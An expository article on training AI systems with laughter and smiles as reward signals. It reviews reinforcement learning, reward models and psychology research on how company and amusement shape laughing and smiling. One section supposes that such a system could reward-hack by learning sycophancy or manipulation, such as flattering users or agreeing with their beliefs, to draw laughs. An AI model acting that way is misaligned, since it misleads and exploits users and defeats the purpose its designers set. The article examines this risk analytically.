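# Laughter and Smiles as Reward Signals for AI

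## What laughter, amusement and reward signals are

Laughter and smiling are among the quickest signs people give of what they feel, and a few developers have trained AI systems on them. They turn a laugh, a smile or a heart emoji into a reward signal, the number that training pushes the system to increase. They hope that people laugh at what they find funny, so that a system that gets more laughs is funnier. But people laugh far more with others around than alone, and Scott, Cai and Billing (2022) report in *Robert Provine*, a review of that researcher's work on laughter, that most laughter has nothing to do with humour. It is therefore unclear what a laugh measures, partly because everyday speech uses some of the relevant words loosely.

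### Expression, feeling, judgement and property

The phrase "they found it funny" can refer to four things. The first is the expression, a laugh or a smile, which a microphone or camera can pick up. The second is the feeling, amusement. The third is a person's judgement of how funny the joke was, which researchers usually collect as a rating on a short scale. We use "funniness" to mean this judgement. The fourth is the property of being funny, which belongs to the joke and not to anyone's reaction to it. People rarely separate the four, probably because they all occur together at a good comedy show.

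Outside a comedy show, laughter, amusement and the judgement that something is funny can easily occur separately. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), the humour researchers Caleb Warren, Adam Barsky and Peter McGraw begin with three everyday responses: people laugh when someone tickles them, feel amused when someone steps on a rake, and remark "that's funny" at a clever play on words. People may laugh without finding anything funny when they are tickled, when they inhale laughing gas (an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Humor*), or when their manager makes a feeble pun. *Pathological laughter as prodromal manifestation of transient ischemic attacks*, a medical case report, describes a disorder in which patients laugh without any matching feeling and cannot control how long the laughter lasts.

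People can also be amused without showing it. At a G7 meeting in 2019, Angela Merkel, then the German chancellor, appeared to hold back a laugh when Donald Trump spoke of his "German blood". *Laughter regulation in solitary and social contexts varies across emotion regulation strategies* (Mitschke, Ziereis and colleagues, 2025) describes the incident and reports a similar split between amusement and facial expression in a laboratory. Forty people listened alone to recorded jokes and rated how funny each one was from 1 to 5, while electrodes tracked the muscles that lift the corners of the mouth, tighten the eyes and furrow the brow. At first they simply listened, but in a later block they had to hide their reactions, and in another they had to reinterpret the jokes to change their emotional meaning.

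Hiding the reaction reduced smiling the most, but the average rating barely changed, from 2.27 to 2.25. Reinterpreting the jokes reduced smiling less but lowered the rating to 2.08. In a second experiment, with forty more people, hiding the reaction lowered ratings from 2.01 to 1.89, a drop small enough to be chance. Everyone went through the blocks in the same order, so some of the decline under reinterpretation may be due to people growing tired of jokes. Tiredness less easily explains why people smiled less when hiding their reactions but rated the jokes about the same.

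Mitschke and colleagues treat the rating as a stand-in for the feeling. This is reasonable, since nobody can measure amusement directly, but how funny people judge something to be can also differ from how amused they feel. A comedy editor on the fifth draft of a sketch can tell that a line works and feel no amusement. Someone overtired can be helpless with amusement at an ordinary word and still rate it one out of five.

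The property of being funny is the hardest of the four to define. Boersema, in *The Philosophy of Humor*, asks whether a joke is funny if a philosopher tells it alone in the forest and nobody laughs. Levinson (1998), in *Humour*, finds it plausible to define a thing as humorous if it tends to produce mirth in appropriate people through their understanding of it, and not for ulterior reasons. On that definition, a joke can be funny without an audience, just as a glass in a cupboard is still fragile. Levinson adds that mirth leads to laughter "though not inevitably".

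Other philosophers think being funny takes more than a tendency to amuse. Patridge and Jordan (2017), in *Fitting Attitude Theory and the Normativity of Jokes*, hold that something is funny when it gives people sufficient reason, of the right kind, to be amused. The reason must be of the right kind because some reasons to be amused have no bearing on whether something is funny. If the comedian Jerry Seinfeld held a loaded pistol to Sarah Silverman's head and ordered her to be amused, she would have a reason of this irrelevant kind. For Patridge and Jordan, calling a joke funny endorses amusement at it, rather than reporting that anyone was amused or predicting that anyone will be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* describes the same pattern in other words of praise, such as "lovable", which means meriting love, whether or not anybody loves the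 person.

An obvious objection is that senses of humour differ, and most people are comfortable with that. Patridge and Jordan reply that a good joke makes amusement reasonable without requiring it, so a listener who isn't amused has made no mistake. Rival theorists say that "funny" is short for "funny to me", so many people who seem to disagree about comedy don't actually disagree. On either view, no instrument detects funniness directly. Anyone who wants to know whether a joke is funny has to rely on people's responses, and people who rate a joke have at least been asked whether it is funny.

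People also confuse the four when judging their own reactions. In 1991 the BBC cricket commentator Jonathan Agnew said on air that a batsman who had stumbled over his wicket "just didn't quite get his leg over", a British euphemism for sex. About thirty seconds later his colleague Brian Johnston was laughing too hard to speak. Listeners still call the recording hilarious, though Scott and colleagues consider the joke pretty thin. They guess that listeners assume it must be funny because it made them laugh. The designer of a system that learns from laughs likewise infers from other people's laughter that they found something funny.

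### How a reward signal shapes a system

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains it with a thermostat that learns to keep a room at 70°F. At each moment, the thermostat reads the temperature and switches the heater on or off. The reward is 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the switching is more or less random and the temperature swings wildly. The rewards gradually adjust the policy, which is the rule for choosing an action based on the temperature. The thermostat learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, without anyone programming that rule.

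A joke-writing system can take the thermostat's place in this example. The system produces an output, such as a pun, and a listener reacts. Software turns the reaction into a number, perhaps 1 for a laugh and 0 for silence. An algorithm then updates the system to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely, and the loop repeats. The update uses only the number, so a delighted laugh and a polite laugh have the same effect unless the designer has found a way to tell them apart.

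In symbols, training looks for the policy that makes the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The usual setup for language models is simpler, with one prompt, one answer and one reward for the whole answer. Training maximises the average reward.

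People cannot sit and react to every answer a system produces during training, so designers often train a second model to do it for them. This is a reward model: it predicts the reward that people would give to an output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method Lambert's book is about, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher. A common formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

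P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a wide gap means near certainty. Designers then train the main system to earn higher scores. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model whose recipe many others followed, used 33,000 prompts to train its reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. In the reinforcement learning, the scores came from the reward model instead of people. Designers commonly subtract a penalty when the system drifts too far from its starting point, because a reward model is only an approximation and training too hard to raise its scores can go wrong.

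A designer can fit a reward model to recorded laughs in the same way as to written comparisons. The model will then predict laughter. Whether it also predicts amusement or funniness depends on how closely each is correlated with laughter, and engineering the model can't establish that because it is a fact about people.

### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a judgment that people give on purpose, such as a star rating, a vote or a thumbs-up. Implicit feedback is a reaction they would have had anyway, such as a laugh, a frown or an irritated second attempt at the same request. A heart emoji has features of both, because people send it deliberately but often don't mean it as a rating.

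Explicit feedback is easier for a machine to use. Li (2024), in *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems*, a survey of systems that learn from people, notes that a click or a slider gives the algorithm a clear number. But repeated clicking tires and bores people, and newcomers need time to learn what each control means. Faces, gestures and speech need no such training. In one scheme Li describes, the designers decide in advance that a happy face counts as 1 and a sad one as 0 or −1. The machine must then interpret the person's expression, and may do so late or badly. Li also points out that a facial expression alone does not identify an emotion.

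Designers accept this because implicit feedback is so plentiful. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied nine weeks of logs from 372 software developers who used an AI coding assistant inside Google. Users pressed the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button on about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns of conversation, or 0.6%, which Nam and colleagues attribute to users having no incentive to stop working and rate an answer. They then had a language model judge the tone of each message that followed an answer, assuming that a message like "thanks, that fixed it" or "this doesn't work" reflects how good the answer was. This found a positive or negative signal in about 8% of turns, more than thirteen times as many, with no extra effort from users.

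The signal was mostly complaints, with roughly seven negative messages for every positive one. In a sample that two of the researchers labelled by hand, the automatic label agreed with theirs 75% of the time. The thirteenfold gain came from typed messages rather than laughs, so it may not carry over to a joke-telling system, but the reason for it probably does, since users of such a system have no more motive than programmers to stop and fill in a form.

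However, more feedback does not guarantee a better system. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) also note that asking users for ratings can be disruptive, so they looked for implicit feedback in two collections of chatbot conversations. They tested whether a model improves when its training uses the content of users' follow-up remarks, such as requests for clarification, as well as whether the remarks were positive or negative. Including the content improved results on a test of short questions but not on a test of longer, more complex ones.

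Laughter looks like the most convenient form of implicit feedback. It comes within moments of the joke and takes no effort from the user, and most phones and laptops already have the microphone and camera needed to record it.

### The argument against rewarding laughter

The worry about using laughter this way comes down to an argument in four premises:

1. Laughing and smiling depend more on company than on funniness.
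2. So a laugh says little about funniness.
3. A system trained to raise a measure finds whatever raises it.
4. So a system rewarded with laughter will learn to please or manipulate people instead of amusing them.

Premise 1 compares the influence of funniness on the expression with that of sociality, the degree to which a situation involves other people, whether they are in the room or only in the laugher's mind. Premise 2 uses this comparison to make a claim about laughter as evidence. If someone out with friends would have laughed at almost anything, hearing that laugh should hardly change anyone's opinion of the joke. Laughter would then be a poor proxy (something measured in place of what one cares about).

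Premise 3 applies to clicks or exam results as much as to laughter. Its best-known form is reward hacking, in which a system raises its reward without serving the purpose people chose the reward for. Li lists this as one drawback of learning from human rewards, noting that the system may reach the highest score in a way its designers did not expect.

Premise 4 depends on both of the claims before it. If warmth, flattery or social pressure draws laughs more easily than good jokes do, training would reinforce those behaviours. The result could be sycophancy, which means telling people what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests, or manipulation, which means influencing people by bypassing or exploiting their judgement. A chatbot might come to agree with whatever a user believes, because people laugh more readily with someone who is on their side. The premise says that the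 system will learn to do this *instead of* amusing people, which is a much stronger claim than that it will learn some of each.

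## Sociality: how company changes laughing and smiling

Most of what people repeat about laughter and company comes from a 1989 diary study. Provine and Fischer asked undergraduates to log, for one week, when they laughed, smiled and talked. The students did all three mostly in company, and least just after waking and just before bed. Later reviews, including the one by Scott and colleagues, usually quote the study's figure that people are 30 times more likely to laugh with others than alone.

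That number leaves out much laughter. *Liberating the mental health and wellbeing benefits of laughing alone* (Gonot-Schoupinsky, Gonot-Schoupinsky and Weeks, 2025) breaks down the diary results by whether the students were using media, such as television or books. There were only 28 students, aged 19 to 27.

| Situation | Chance of laughing with others, compared with alone |
|---|---|
| Without media | 32 times as high |
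| With media | About the same |
| All situations together | 5 times as high |

Provine left media out of the headline figure because he regarded a sitcom as a kind of company. In the magazine profile *What's So Friggin' Funny?*, Johnson (2007) quotes him as setting aside "simulated social environments like laugh tracks on television". Gonot-Schoupinsky and colleagues object that watching a video or reading alone is its own form of solitude. The table's media row matters most for a joke-telling system, because someone reading a chatbot's jokes on a phone is in much the same position as a student alone with a comic novel. Students in that position laughed roughly as readily as they did with friends.

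Television probably made the difference by giving students something to laugh at. A student alone in a quiet room lacks jokes, gossip and funny mishaps as well as company. The 32-fold gap therefore combines the effect of company with the effect of funny things happening, and a diary can't separate the two because other people do most of the funny things.

Provine and Fischer concluded that laughs and smiles have limited value as signs of a person's ongoing emotional state because they are brief social acts. This conclusion is fairly narrow, since it concerns mood. A laugh could still be a good sign that the last thing someone heard was funny, even if it is a poor sign of whether they are having a good week.

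Few studies have checked the 30-fold figure. Gonot-Schoupinsky and colleagues searched five databases and found only one other study that tracked how often people laugh alone. In that study, by Martin and Kuiper, 80 people aged 17 to 79 kept a record for three days, and 11.6% of their laughs happened when they were alone. The size of the effect this implies depends on how much time they spent alone. They laughed 7.6 times as often per hour in company if they were alone for half their waking hours, but only 2.5 times as often if they were alone for a quarter of them.

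Diaries also miss laughs. Stieger, Volsa and colleagues (2024), in *Laughter in everyday life*, point out that people forget to write laughs down, or feel rude getting out a notebook during a conversation. An earlier study that tape-recorded conversations found more laughter than diaries had. Since this awkwardness arises only in company, diaries may well underestimate how much more people laugh with others than alone. Stieger and colleagues instead gave 52 people a wristband with a single button to press whenever they laughed. Over four weeks, people logged an average of 2.5 belly laughs a day and a fit of laughter about every fourth day, and rated themselves happier when laughing than at random moments. But they couldn't use the button to record whether anyone else was there.

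The largest recent study, *Laughing During Conversations, But Not in Response to Digital Media* (Hajek, Sutin and colleagues, 2025), asked 5,000 German adults on which occasions they laugh. Conversation was the most common answer, at 83%, but 65% said they laugh at digital media and 34% while reading. People could choose several occasions and did not say how often they laughed on each, so the survey gives no new ratio to compare with Provine's. Frequent laughers differ most from everyone else in whether they laugh in conversation. Among people who laugh almost every day, 94% do, compared with 54% of those who almost never laugh. For digital media the gap is about half as wide, 68% against 47.5%.

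### Laughter in conversation

In a second study, published in 1993, Provine studied what people laugh at in conversation. Observers listened in on young adults in public places and noted 1,200 episodes of laughter, recording who had been speaking, who laughed and what the speaker had just said. Speakers laughed 46% more than their listeners. The observers found only 10 to 15% of the remarks just before a laugh even remotely humorous. Johnson's profile lists some of the others, including "I see your point" and "Put those cigarettes away."

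Provine's original summary is more careful than most retellings. It describes the remarks as not seeming humorous *outside of the conversational context*. "There's Andre", another remark that got a laugh, could be very funny if Andre has just walked in wearing the jacket that everyone made fun of at lunch. Provine denied that the remarks looked dull only because the reader was missing the context. Still, anyone judging a remark on paper can't hear the tone of voice or the earlier conversation, so the true share of laughs with something funny behind them is probably higher than 15%.

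The study also started with laughs and looked at what came before them. It can therefore estimate what share of laughs follow a joke, but not what share of jokes get a laugh, and a designer needs to know both. Suppose that 1% of all remarks are jokes, but 12% of the remarks just before a laugh are. For someone who heard a laugh but not the remark before it, the probability that the remark was a joke would rise from 1% to 12%, though it still probably wasn't one. Laughter can therefore carry a good deal of information about funniness even if most laughs have other causes.

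The finding about speakers is a more practical problem for a voice assistant. Many of a user's laughs will come at the end of the user's own sentences, as with "I should do that, but I'm too lazy!", also from Johnson's list. If the software credits each laugh to whatever the assistant said last, it will reward the assistant for laughs it didn't cause. A system that tells jokes to a silent listener has less of this problem because it resembles a stand-up comedian, who reverses the usual pattern by keeping a straight face while the audience laughs.

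### The same joke in different company

Unlike a diary study, an experiment can show everyone the same material and change only who is in the room. *Social Facilitation of Laughter and Smiles in Preschool Children* (Addyman, Fogelquist and colleagues, 2018) reports such an experiment with 20 children, aged from two years seven months to four years one month, at a preschool in Twickenham. The children watched three videos of *Bernard Bear*, a slapstick cartoon without dialogue. Each child saw one video alone, one with another child and one in a group of six or eight, in an order that varied between children. The researchers later counted laughs and smiles from recordings. After each video, a staff member the children knew asked each child separately how funny it was, using pictures of a happy face ("very funny"), a neutral face ("quite funny") and a sad face ("not funny").

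| | Alone | In a pair | In a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average laughs per child | 0.9 | 7.6 | 8.2 |
| Average smiles per child | 4.1 | 11.4 | 11.9 |
| Children answering "very funny", out of 20 | 11 | 12 | 13 |

The children laughed more than eight times as much in company as alone and smiled almost three times as much, but found the cartoons about equally funny. Company also affected laughter more than smiling in the 1989 diary, where Addyman and colleagues put the figures at over 30 times for laughs and over six for smiles. Among the children, one companion had nearly the same effect as seven. This surprised the researchers, because a bigger group should have produced more laughter if children were simply catching it from each other.

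The eightfold ratio depends on very few laughs. More than half of the children did not laugh when alone, and one child produced more than half of the laughs in that condition (10.5, an average of two counts). Two adults also stood just behind the child, outside a low screen, so no child was completely alone. The adults kept their faces neutral, and some of the smiling children tried to catch their eye. Straight-faced adults may discourage a three-year-old from laughing, so some of the gap may be due to them rather than to the missing friend.

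The ratings are weaker evidence than the laughs. Addyman and colleagues call the children's answers "often quite arbitrary" and recommend adding an unfunny video in future to check that children understand the question. More than half of the children chose the top rating even when alone, so there was little room for company to raise the ratings. The researchers had also calculated that 17 children would be enough to detect a large effect on laughter, but a sample of 20 could easily miss a modest effect on a three-point scale.

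Addyman and colleagues summarise similar experiments that the psychologist Antony Chapman ran with older children in the 1970s. Seven- and eight-year-olds listened to funny recordings through headphones, so Chapman could separate the effect of having company from that of sharing the joke. They laughed and smiled least when alone, more beside a child who was not listening, and most beside a child listening to the same thing. In a follow-up, each child sat with two companions who were secretly helping Chapman. The more the companions looked at each other instead of the child, the less the child laughed, whether or not the child believed the companions were hearing the same recording. *Eye Contact, Physical Proximity and Laughter* describes another headphone experiment, in which seven-year-olds laughed, smiled and made eye contact more when they sat closer to a companion who was also listening.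 The other person's attention seems to matter as well as their presence.

In the first of these experiments, Chapman also found that the children who laughed and smiled most rated the material funniest. This makes it harder to conclude from the research that laughter is unrelated to funniness, even though the children also laughed more in company. Addyman and colleagues did not find a link between laughter and ratings, possibly because the children they studied were too young to rate funniness.

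The best test among adults is an experiment by Devereux and Ginsburg (2001), in which 162 participants watched a funny clip alone, with a friend or with a stranger of the same sex. People in pairs laughed more often and for longer, but the groups did not differ in how funny they rated the clip or how amused they said they felt. The sample was eight times the size of the preschool one, and adults can be expected to understand the rating questions. After adjusting for those ratings, Devereux and Ginsburg found that pairs of strangers laughed more often than people who watched alone. They suggest that the demands of a situation may predict laughter better than how social it is. Strangers watching a comedy together are under some pressure to show each other that they are enjoying it, which old friends may not bother to do.

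### Smiling at people who aren't there

Smiling depends on company outside the laboratory too. *A radical new theory proposes that facial expressions are not emotional displays* (Young, 2018) describes a study in which bowlers smiled when they turned round to face their friends, not when they scored a strike. Addyman and colleagues describe similar observations of 22 gold medallists at the Barcelona Olympics, who smiled most while face to face with the people presenting the medals and only occasionally during the rest of the ceremony.

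The medallists were presumably happy throughout, so a change in happiness probably doesn't explain the change in smiling. But nobody measured their feelings from minute to minute, and athletes may feel they should look serious during a national anthem. The bowlers had perhaps a second between seeing the pins fall and turning round, so a smile had little time to form.

Fridlund (1991), in *Sociality of Solitary Smiling*, tested whether the other person has to be in the room at all. Sixty-four students watched a 13-minute tape of babies, a dog, sea otters and a comedy sketch with Steve Martin. They did so in one of four situations, with 16 students in each:

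- They came to the laboratory by themselves and watched alone.
- They came with a friend and watched alone, believing that the friend was down the hall taking psychological tests.
- They came with a friend and watched alone, believing that the friend was down the hall watching the same tape.
- They watched sitting next to the friend.

Electrodes on the students' cheeks measured how much they smiled. Fridlund told the students the electrodes were picking up brain waves, so that they would not think about their faces. At the end, the students rated how happy they had felt during the tape, from 0 to 100.

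Students who thought their friend was watching the tape elsewhere smiled about as much as those sitting next to their friend, and clearly more than those who came alone. Yet they reported the least happiness of any group, averaging 54, compared with 58 for students who came alone and 65 for those beside a friend, though these differences were small enough to be due to chance. Students who thought their friend was taking tests smiled slightly more than those who came alone, but that difference could also be due to chance. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Audience effects on solitary faces during imagery*, Fridlund, Sabini and colleagues (1990) asked people to imagine enjoying themselves instead of showing them a tape. People smiled more when they imagined a scene with other people in it.

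Fridlund also described the videotape experiment to 24 undergraduates and to five graduate students who studied faces and emotion, and asked them to predict the results. Both groups wrongly expected smiling and happiness to rise together. One undergraduate explained, "Naturally, happier people smile more."

The experiment doesn't settle how closely smiling follows happiness. Fridlund's test statistics imply that smiling shared about 16% of its variation with the viewing situation and about 5% with happiness, so most of the variation was related to neither. Each student also gave a single rating for the whole tape, which couldn't show whether they enjoyed the sketch more than the otters. And Fridlund asked about happiness instead of amusement, although the two ratings were closely related in a pilot with 12 people.

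### Signals or readouts

These results are part of a long debate about what expressions are for. On the readout view, which psychologists call basic emotions theory, each basic emotion produces its own expression, and people learn social rules for when to hide it or fake it. A smile in an empty room should then be the most trustworthy kind, since there is nobody to fake it for. Fridlund recalls in *The Behavioral Ecology View of Facial Displays, 25 Years Later* (2015) that he started out on this side, but he now defends the opposite view. He and Carlos Crivelli argue in *Facial Displays Are Tools for Social Influence* (2018) that expressions are signals people use to influence each other. On their view, a smile signals what the smiler is likely to do next, for example that an approach will be friendly, and does not depend on any particular feeling.

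Part of Crivelli and Fridlund's evidence comes from the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea, where people take the wide-eyed, gasping face that Westerners call fearful to be a threat. The evidence on smiling supports them less, because Trobrianders connected a smiling face with feeling good as well as with laughing and the magic of attraction. Crivelli and Fridlund acknowledge that they are in the minority, citing a poll in which 80% of prominent emotion researchers agreed that some facial displays are universal expressions of emotion.

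Each side accuses the other of being able to explain away any result. A defender of the readout view can say that the bowlers felt like smiling at the pins but followed a social rule about when to show it. Crivelli and Fridlund complain that researchers invoke such rules only when a prediction fails. But defenders of the signal view can also explain away smiles that seem to count against it. Fridlund says that people can be social while alone, for instance when they talk to pets, houseplants or errant golf balls, and if all of these count as social, it is hard to find a smile that doesn't. Gonot-Schoupinsky and colleagues make much the same complaint about laughter, arguing that psychologists have explained away solitary laughter by defining solitude so that nobody counts as alone.

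Fridlund's experiments are more persuasive than the list because they test whether changing the imagined audience changes smiling. Other experiments that changed who could see whom had mixed results. In *The effect of being watched on facial EMG and autonomic activity*, people looked at a live person who was either smiling or keeping a neutral face. The activity of their own smiling muscles differed more between the two expressions when they believed the person could see them. In *Smiling in Pain*, people receiving painful stimulation smiled just as much when a computer screen blocked the view between them and the experimenter.

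Even if the signal view is right, laughter may still be good evidence that someone found something funny. Drivers use their indicators for other people and may not bother on an empty road, but an indicator is still a good guide to which way a car will turn. Similarly, people could laugh mainly when somebody is there to receive the signal, and often mean "I found that funny". Crivelli and Fridlund would resist the comparison, since they deny that expressions depend on an inner state. The experiments on company can't settle the point in their favour, because they mostly test when people send the signal, not what it means.

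### Whether company matters more than funniness

Premise 1 is that laughing and smiling depend *more* on company than on funniness. The research so far supports a weaker claim, that company has a large effect. Addyman and colleagues changed the company and kept the cartoons about equally funny. Fridlund showed everyone the same tape, and Devereux and Ginsburg showed everyone the same clip. None of them tried a dull video, so their studies don't show how much difference funniness makes. Two three-year-olds would probably laugh less at a weather forecast than at *Bernard Bear*, even though the company is the same.

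A fair comparison of the effects of funniness and company would show both strong and weak material to people alone and in company. *The Intensity of Facial Expression is Determined by Underlying Affective State* (1994) comes closest. It tested Fridlund's proposal by varying the strength of the emotional material, how social the situation was and whom people were with, and found that the social situation mattered as well as the feeling. Even a study like this can rank the two effects only for the range of material and company it covers. If both jokes are excellent and people hear them either alone or in a full theatre, company will have the larger effect. Funniness will have the larger effect if one joke is excellent, the other is terrible and people hear both with the same friend.

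Company may also make things funnier, in which case the extra laughter would partly reflect extra amusement. Scott and colleagues cite research in which people enjoyed activities more when they did them with others, and Mitschke and colleagues found that people rated jokes higher when another person's laughter followed. But ratings did not change in the experiments on company, which is evidence against this explanation. Devereux and Ginsburg's result is the strongest evidence because they asked adults directly about both funniness and amusement.

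For someone building a system, the size of the effect matters less than whether people hear the jokes being compared in similar company. If half the users hear a pun at a party and the other half hear a riddle alone, the pun will probably get more laughs whatever its quality. If everyone hears both jokes alone, company can't explain why one gets more laughs.

A chatbot may count as company. Crivelli and Fridlund include virtual agents, along with imaginary people and animals, among the partners to whom people direct facial expressions. If they are right, a user alone with a talking assistant is in a partly social situation, and how social it feels depends on the assistant's voice, its manner and how attentive it seems. In Chapman's research, children laughed less when their companions looked away, so an assistant that seemed more attentive might get more laughs from the same jokes.

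## Amusement: how closely laughter follows funniness

People laugh much more in company than alone, but that doesn't make laughter poor evidence of funniness. Company may well explain why people laugh as much as they do. But someone choosing between two jokes wants to know whether the same person, in the same situation, laughs more at the joke they find funnier.

A made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose Maya, when alone, laughs at 10% of the jokes she finds funny and 1% of the jokes she doesn't. With friends, she laughs at 80% and 8%. Company multiplies her laughter by eight, about as much as it did in the study by Addyman and colleagues, where the children found the cartoons no funnier in company. But in both settings Maya is ten times as likely to laugh at a joke she finds funny as at one she doesn't, so her laugh is equally good evidence that she found a joke funny. Premise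 2 would follow if company made her laugh at nearly everything, say 80% of the funny jokes and 70% of the rest. To find out how closely laughter follows funniness, researchers have to record people's reactions to jokes and also ask them how funny the jokes were.

### The same person, joke by joke

Mitschke and colleagues did this in their first two experiments, each with 40 people listening alone. Each joke consisted of a question and an answer of a word or two. Listeners heard the question, pressed the space bar when they wanted the answer, and rated the joke a few seconds later. The researchers combined the signals from the electrodes into a smile index:

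smile index = mouth-corner muscle + eye muscle − brow muscle

They measured how far the index rose above its level just before the punchline, and standardised the readings for each person so that someone with a lively face did not count for more than someone with a stiff one.

When people could react freely, they smiled more at the jokes they found funnier. Smiling rose more after jokes they rated 2 out of 5 than after jokes they rated 1, by 0.27 on the standardised scale in the first experiment and 0.32 in the second. Between jokes rated 5 and jokes rated 1, the differences were 1.47 and 2.56. The average rating was only about 2, so most of the jokes were weak, but smiling varied with funniness even among the weak ones.

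A camera recording one person listening alone would therefore provide a useful signal, as long as the software compares the person's face after the punchline with their face just before it. Otherwise, someone already smiling at a text message would appear to find every joke funny.

Other researchers report the relationship as a correlation, where 1 means smiling and amusement rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. *Coherence between emotion and facial expression* (Reisenzein, Studtmann and Horstmann, 2013) reviews seven laboratory results from tracking the same people across many jokes, cartoons or moments of a film. The average correlations range from 0.56 to 0.73. The highest comes from a 2005 experiment by Iris Mauss and colleagues, in which people continuously rated their amusement during a funny film while observers rated how intensely they were smiling. That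 experiment also found that smiling followed amusement more closely when the amusement was stronger, so a camera should gauge amusement more accurately with strong comedy than with mild puns.

Electrodes can detect muscle activity too faint to see, but this doesn't seem to help. Two of the seven results come from electrodes on the smiling muscle, and at 0.63 and 0.56 they are no higher than those from visible smiles. Reisenzein and colleagues suggest that electrodes also pick up activity unrelated to smiling. A camera may therefore lose little by missing the faintest smiles.

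People evidently don't need to smile at a joke to know that they like it. When Mitschke and colleagues pooled both experiments, which gave them a better chance of detecting a drop in ratings, hiding a smile still had no significant effect. This is evidence against another possible problem, that ratings partly measure the smile because people rate a joke after smiling at it and may take the smile as a sign that the joke was good.

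### Comparing different people

Ruch (2005) proposes in *Will the real relationship between facial expression and affective experience please stand up*, first published in 1995, that the correlation between smiling and amusement depends on how researchers calculate it. For a within-person correlation, they compare one person's smiling and amusement across many jokes. For a between-person correlation, they give each person one score for smiling and one for amusement, then test whether the people who smiled most were also the most amused.

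In Ruch's 1995 experiment, the within-person correlation between how funny people rated jokes and cartoons and how much they smiled averaged 0.71. Reisenzein and colleagues list four between-person correlations, all for funny films: 0.32, 0.42, 0.47 and 0.57. The last comes from a later study by Ruch of cheerfulness. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is about 50% for Ruch's within-person result and between 10% and 32% for the between-person ones.

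People differ in how much they smile for a given amount of amusement. Suppose Ann and Ben both rate three jokes 1, 3 and 5. Ann smiles at them for zero, one and two seconds, and Ben for four, six and eight. Smile length correlates perfectly with ratings for each of them, but Ann smiles for less time at her favourite joke than Ben does at his least favourite. People also use rating scales differently, and one person's 3 may be another's 5. Some of the gap between the within-person and between-person correlations may instead arise because the between-person studies combined everything in a film, including the parts that weren't funny.

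A system that adds up raw smiles from all its users will mostly learn the preferences of people who smile a lot. Comparing each reaction with that user's own average would remove much of this problem, but the system would first need to record each user's reactions to a fair number of jokes.

The kind of smile matters too. *Are Clowns Good for Everyone?*, a study of hospital patients visited by a clown, counted smiles that crinkle the eyes (Duchenne smiles) separately from smiles that don't. Patients who gave more Duchenne smiles found the visit funnier (a correlation of 0.57), as did patients who laughed audibly more often (0.46). But patients who gave more of the other smiles enjoyed taking part less (−0.62), and they also tended to feel more uneasy, though that link could be due to chance. Software that counted every smile as a success would therefore have rewarded some smiles that went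 with less enjoyment and possibly more unease.

Averaging over many viewers can cancel out some of the differences between them. In *Automatic facial coding predicts self-report of emotion, advertisement and brand effects*, software read people's faces while they watched commercials. On average across viewers, the commercials that people smiled at more got higher ratings for joy. The same facial movements also went with higher ratings for surprise, and the study could not separate the two feelings because the commercials were mostly pleasant. The software could therefore help identify which commercials viewers enjoyed, but not whether they found them funny.

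### Amusement and other emotions

Amusement shows on the face more reliably than most feelings do. The table gives the figures Reisenzein and colleagues collected. The middle column is the share of people who showed at least part of the expression that basic emotions theory predicts.

| Emotion | People showing some of the expression | Average within-person correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Amusement | 57–100% | 0.56 to 0.73 |
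| Other positive feelings | No figures | 0.04 to 0.36 |
| Surprise | Usually under 40% | 0.46 (one study) |
| Disgust | 11–37% | 0.04 to 0.35 |
| Sadness | No figures | 0.10 to 0.40, and 0.74 in one study |
| Anger | 4% (one study) | 0.19 (one study) |
| Fear | 6–33% | 0.06 to 0.11 |

The 0.74 for sadness probably overstates the link, because the film in that study showed a woman crying and viewers may have been copying her face. The figures for disgust leave out a study that counted a furrowed brow as a sign of disgust, because that measure is doubtful. In *Structural neuroanatomy of human facial behaviors*, 73% of participants said that a video disgusted them at least a little, but how disgusted they felt was unrelated to how much they furrowed their brows.

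The row for other positive feelings matters for training a system on smiles in general. Most of those studies showed people pleasant pictures or asked them to imagine happy scenes, and how good people felt was only weakly related to how much they smiled. A smile is therefore much better evidence that someone found a joke funny than that they were satisfied with an answer to a tax question.

The link between emotion and expression seems weaker in a more recent review. In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) combined studies of happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise. The average effect size for an emotion and its full expression occurring together was 0.13, or 0.23 when they also counted partial expressions. The average correlation between the strength of the feeling and that of the expression was 0.30. They concluded that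 the six emotions don't reliably come with the expected faces.

Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023) reply in *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals* that the same numbers support the opposite conclusion. They calculate that the association is up to one and a half times as large as the average effect in social psychology. The disagreement is partly about what "reliably" means, since a link can be strong by the standards of psychology and still too weak to infer one person's mood from one photograph.

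Their other objection, which matters more here, is that the main analysis of happiness excluded studies of amusement and the review also excluded within-person designs. Those studies bear most directly on jokes, and within-person studies of amusement have the highest correlations in the table, apart from the doubtful 0.74 for sadness. The 0.30 is a good reason to distrust claims that software can read every emotion from a face, but it is not an estimate of how well smiling tracks funniness.

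Neither of the two main families of emotion theories explains the uneven results well. *Coherence of emotional response systems* (Mauss, Zerwas and colleagues, 2024) describes one family in which a central mechanism triggers the feeling, the expression and the bodily changes together. That mechanism alone would make all emotions show on the face about equally well. In the other family, there is no such mechanism and the parts of an emotion need not occur together, which fits fear better than amusement. Mauss and colleagues take a middle position and expect how closely the parts agree to vary with the emotion, the person and the context.

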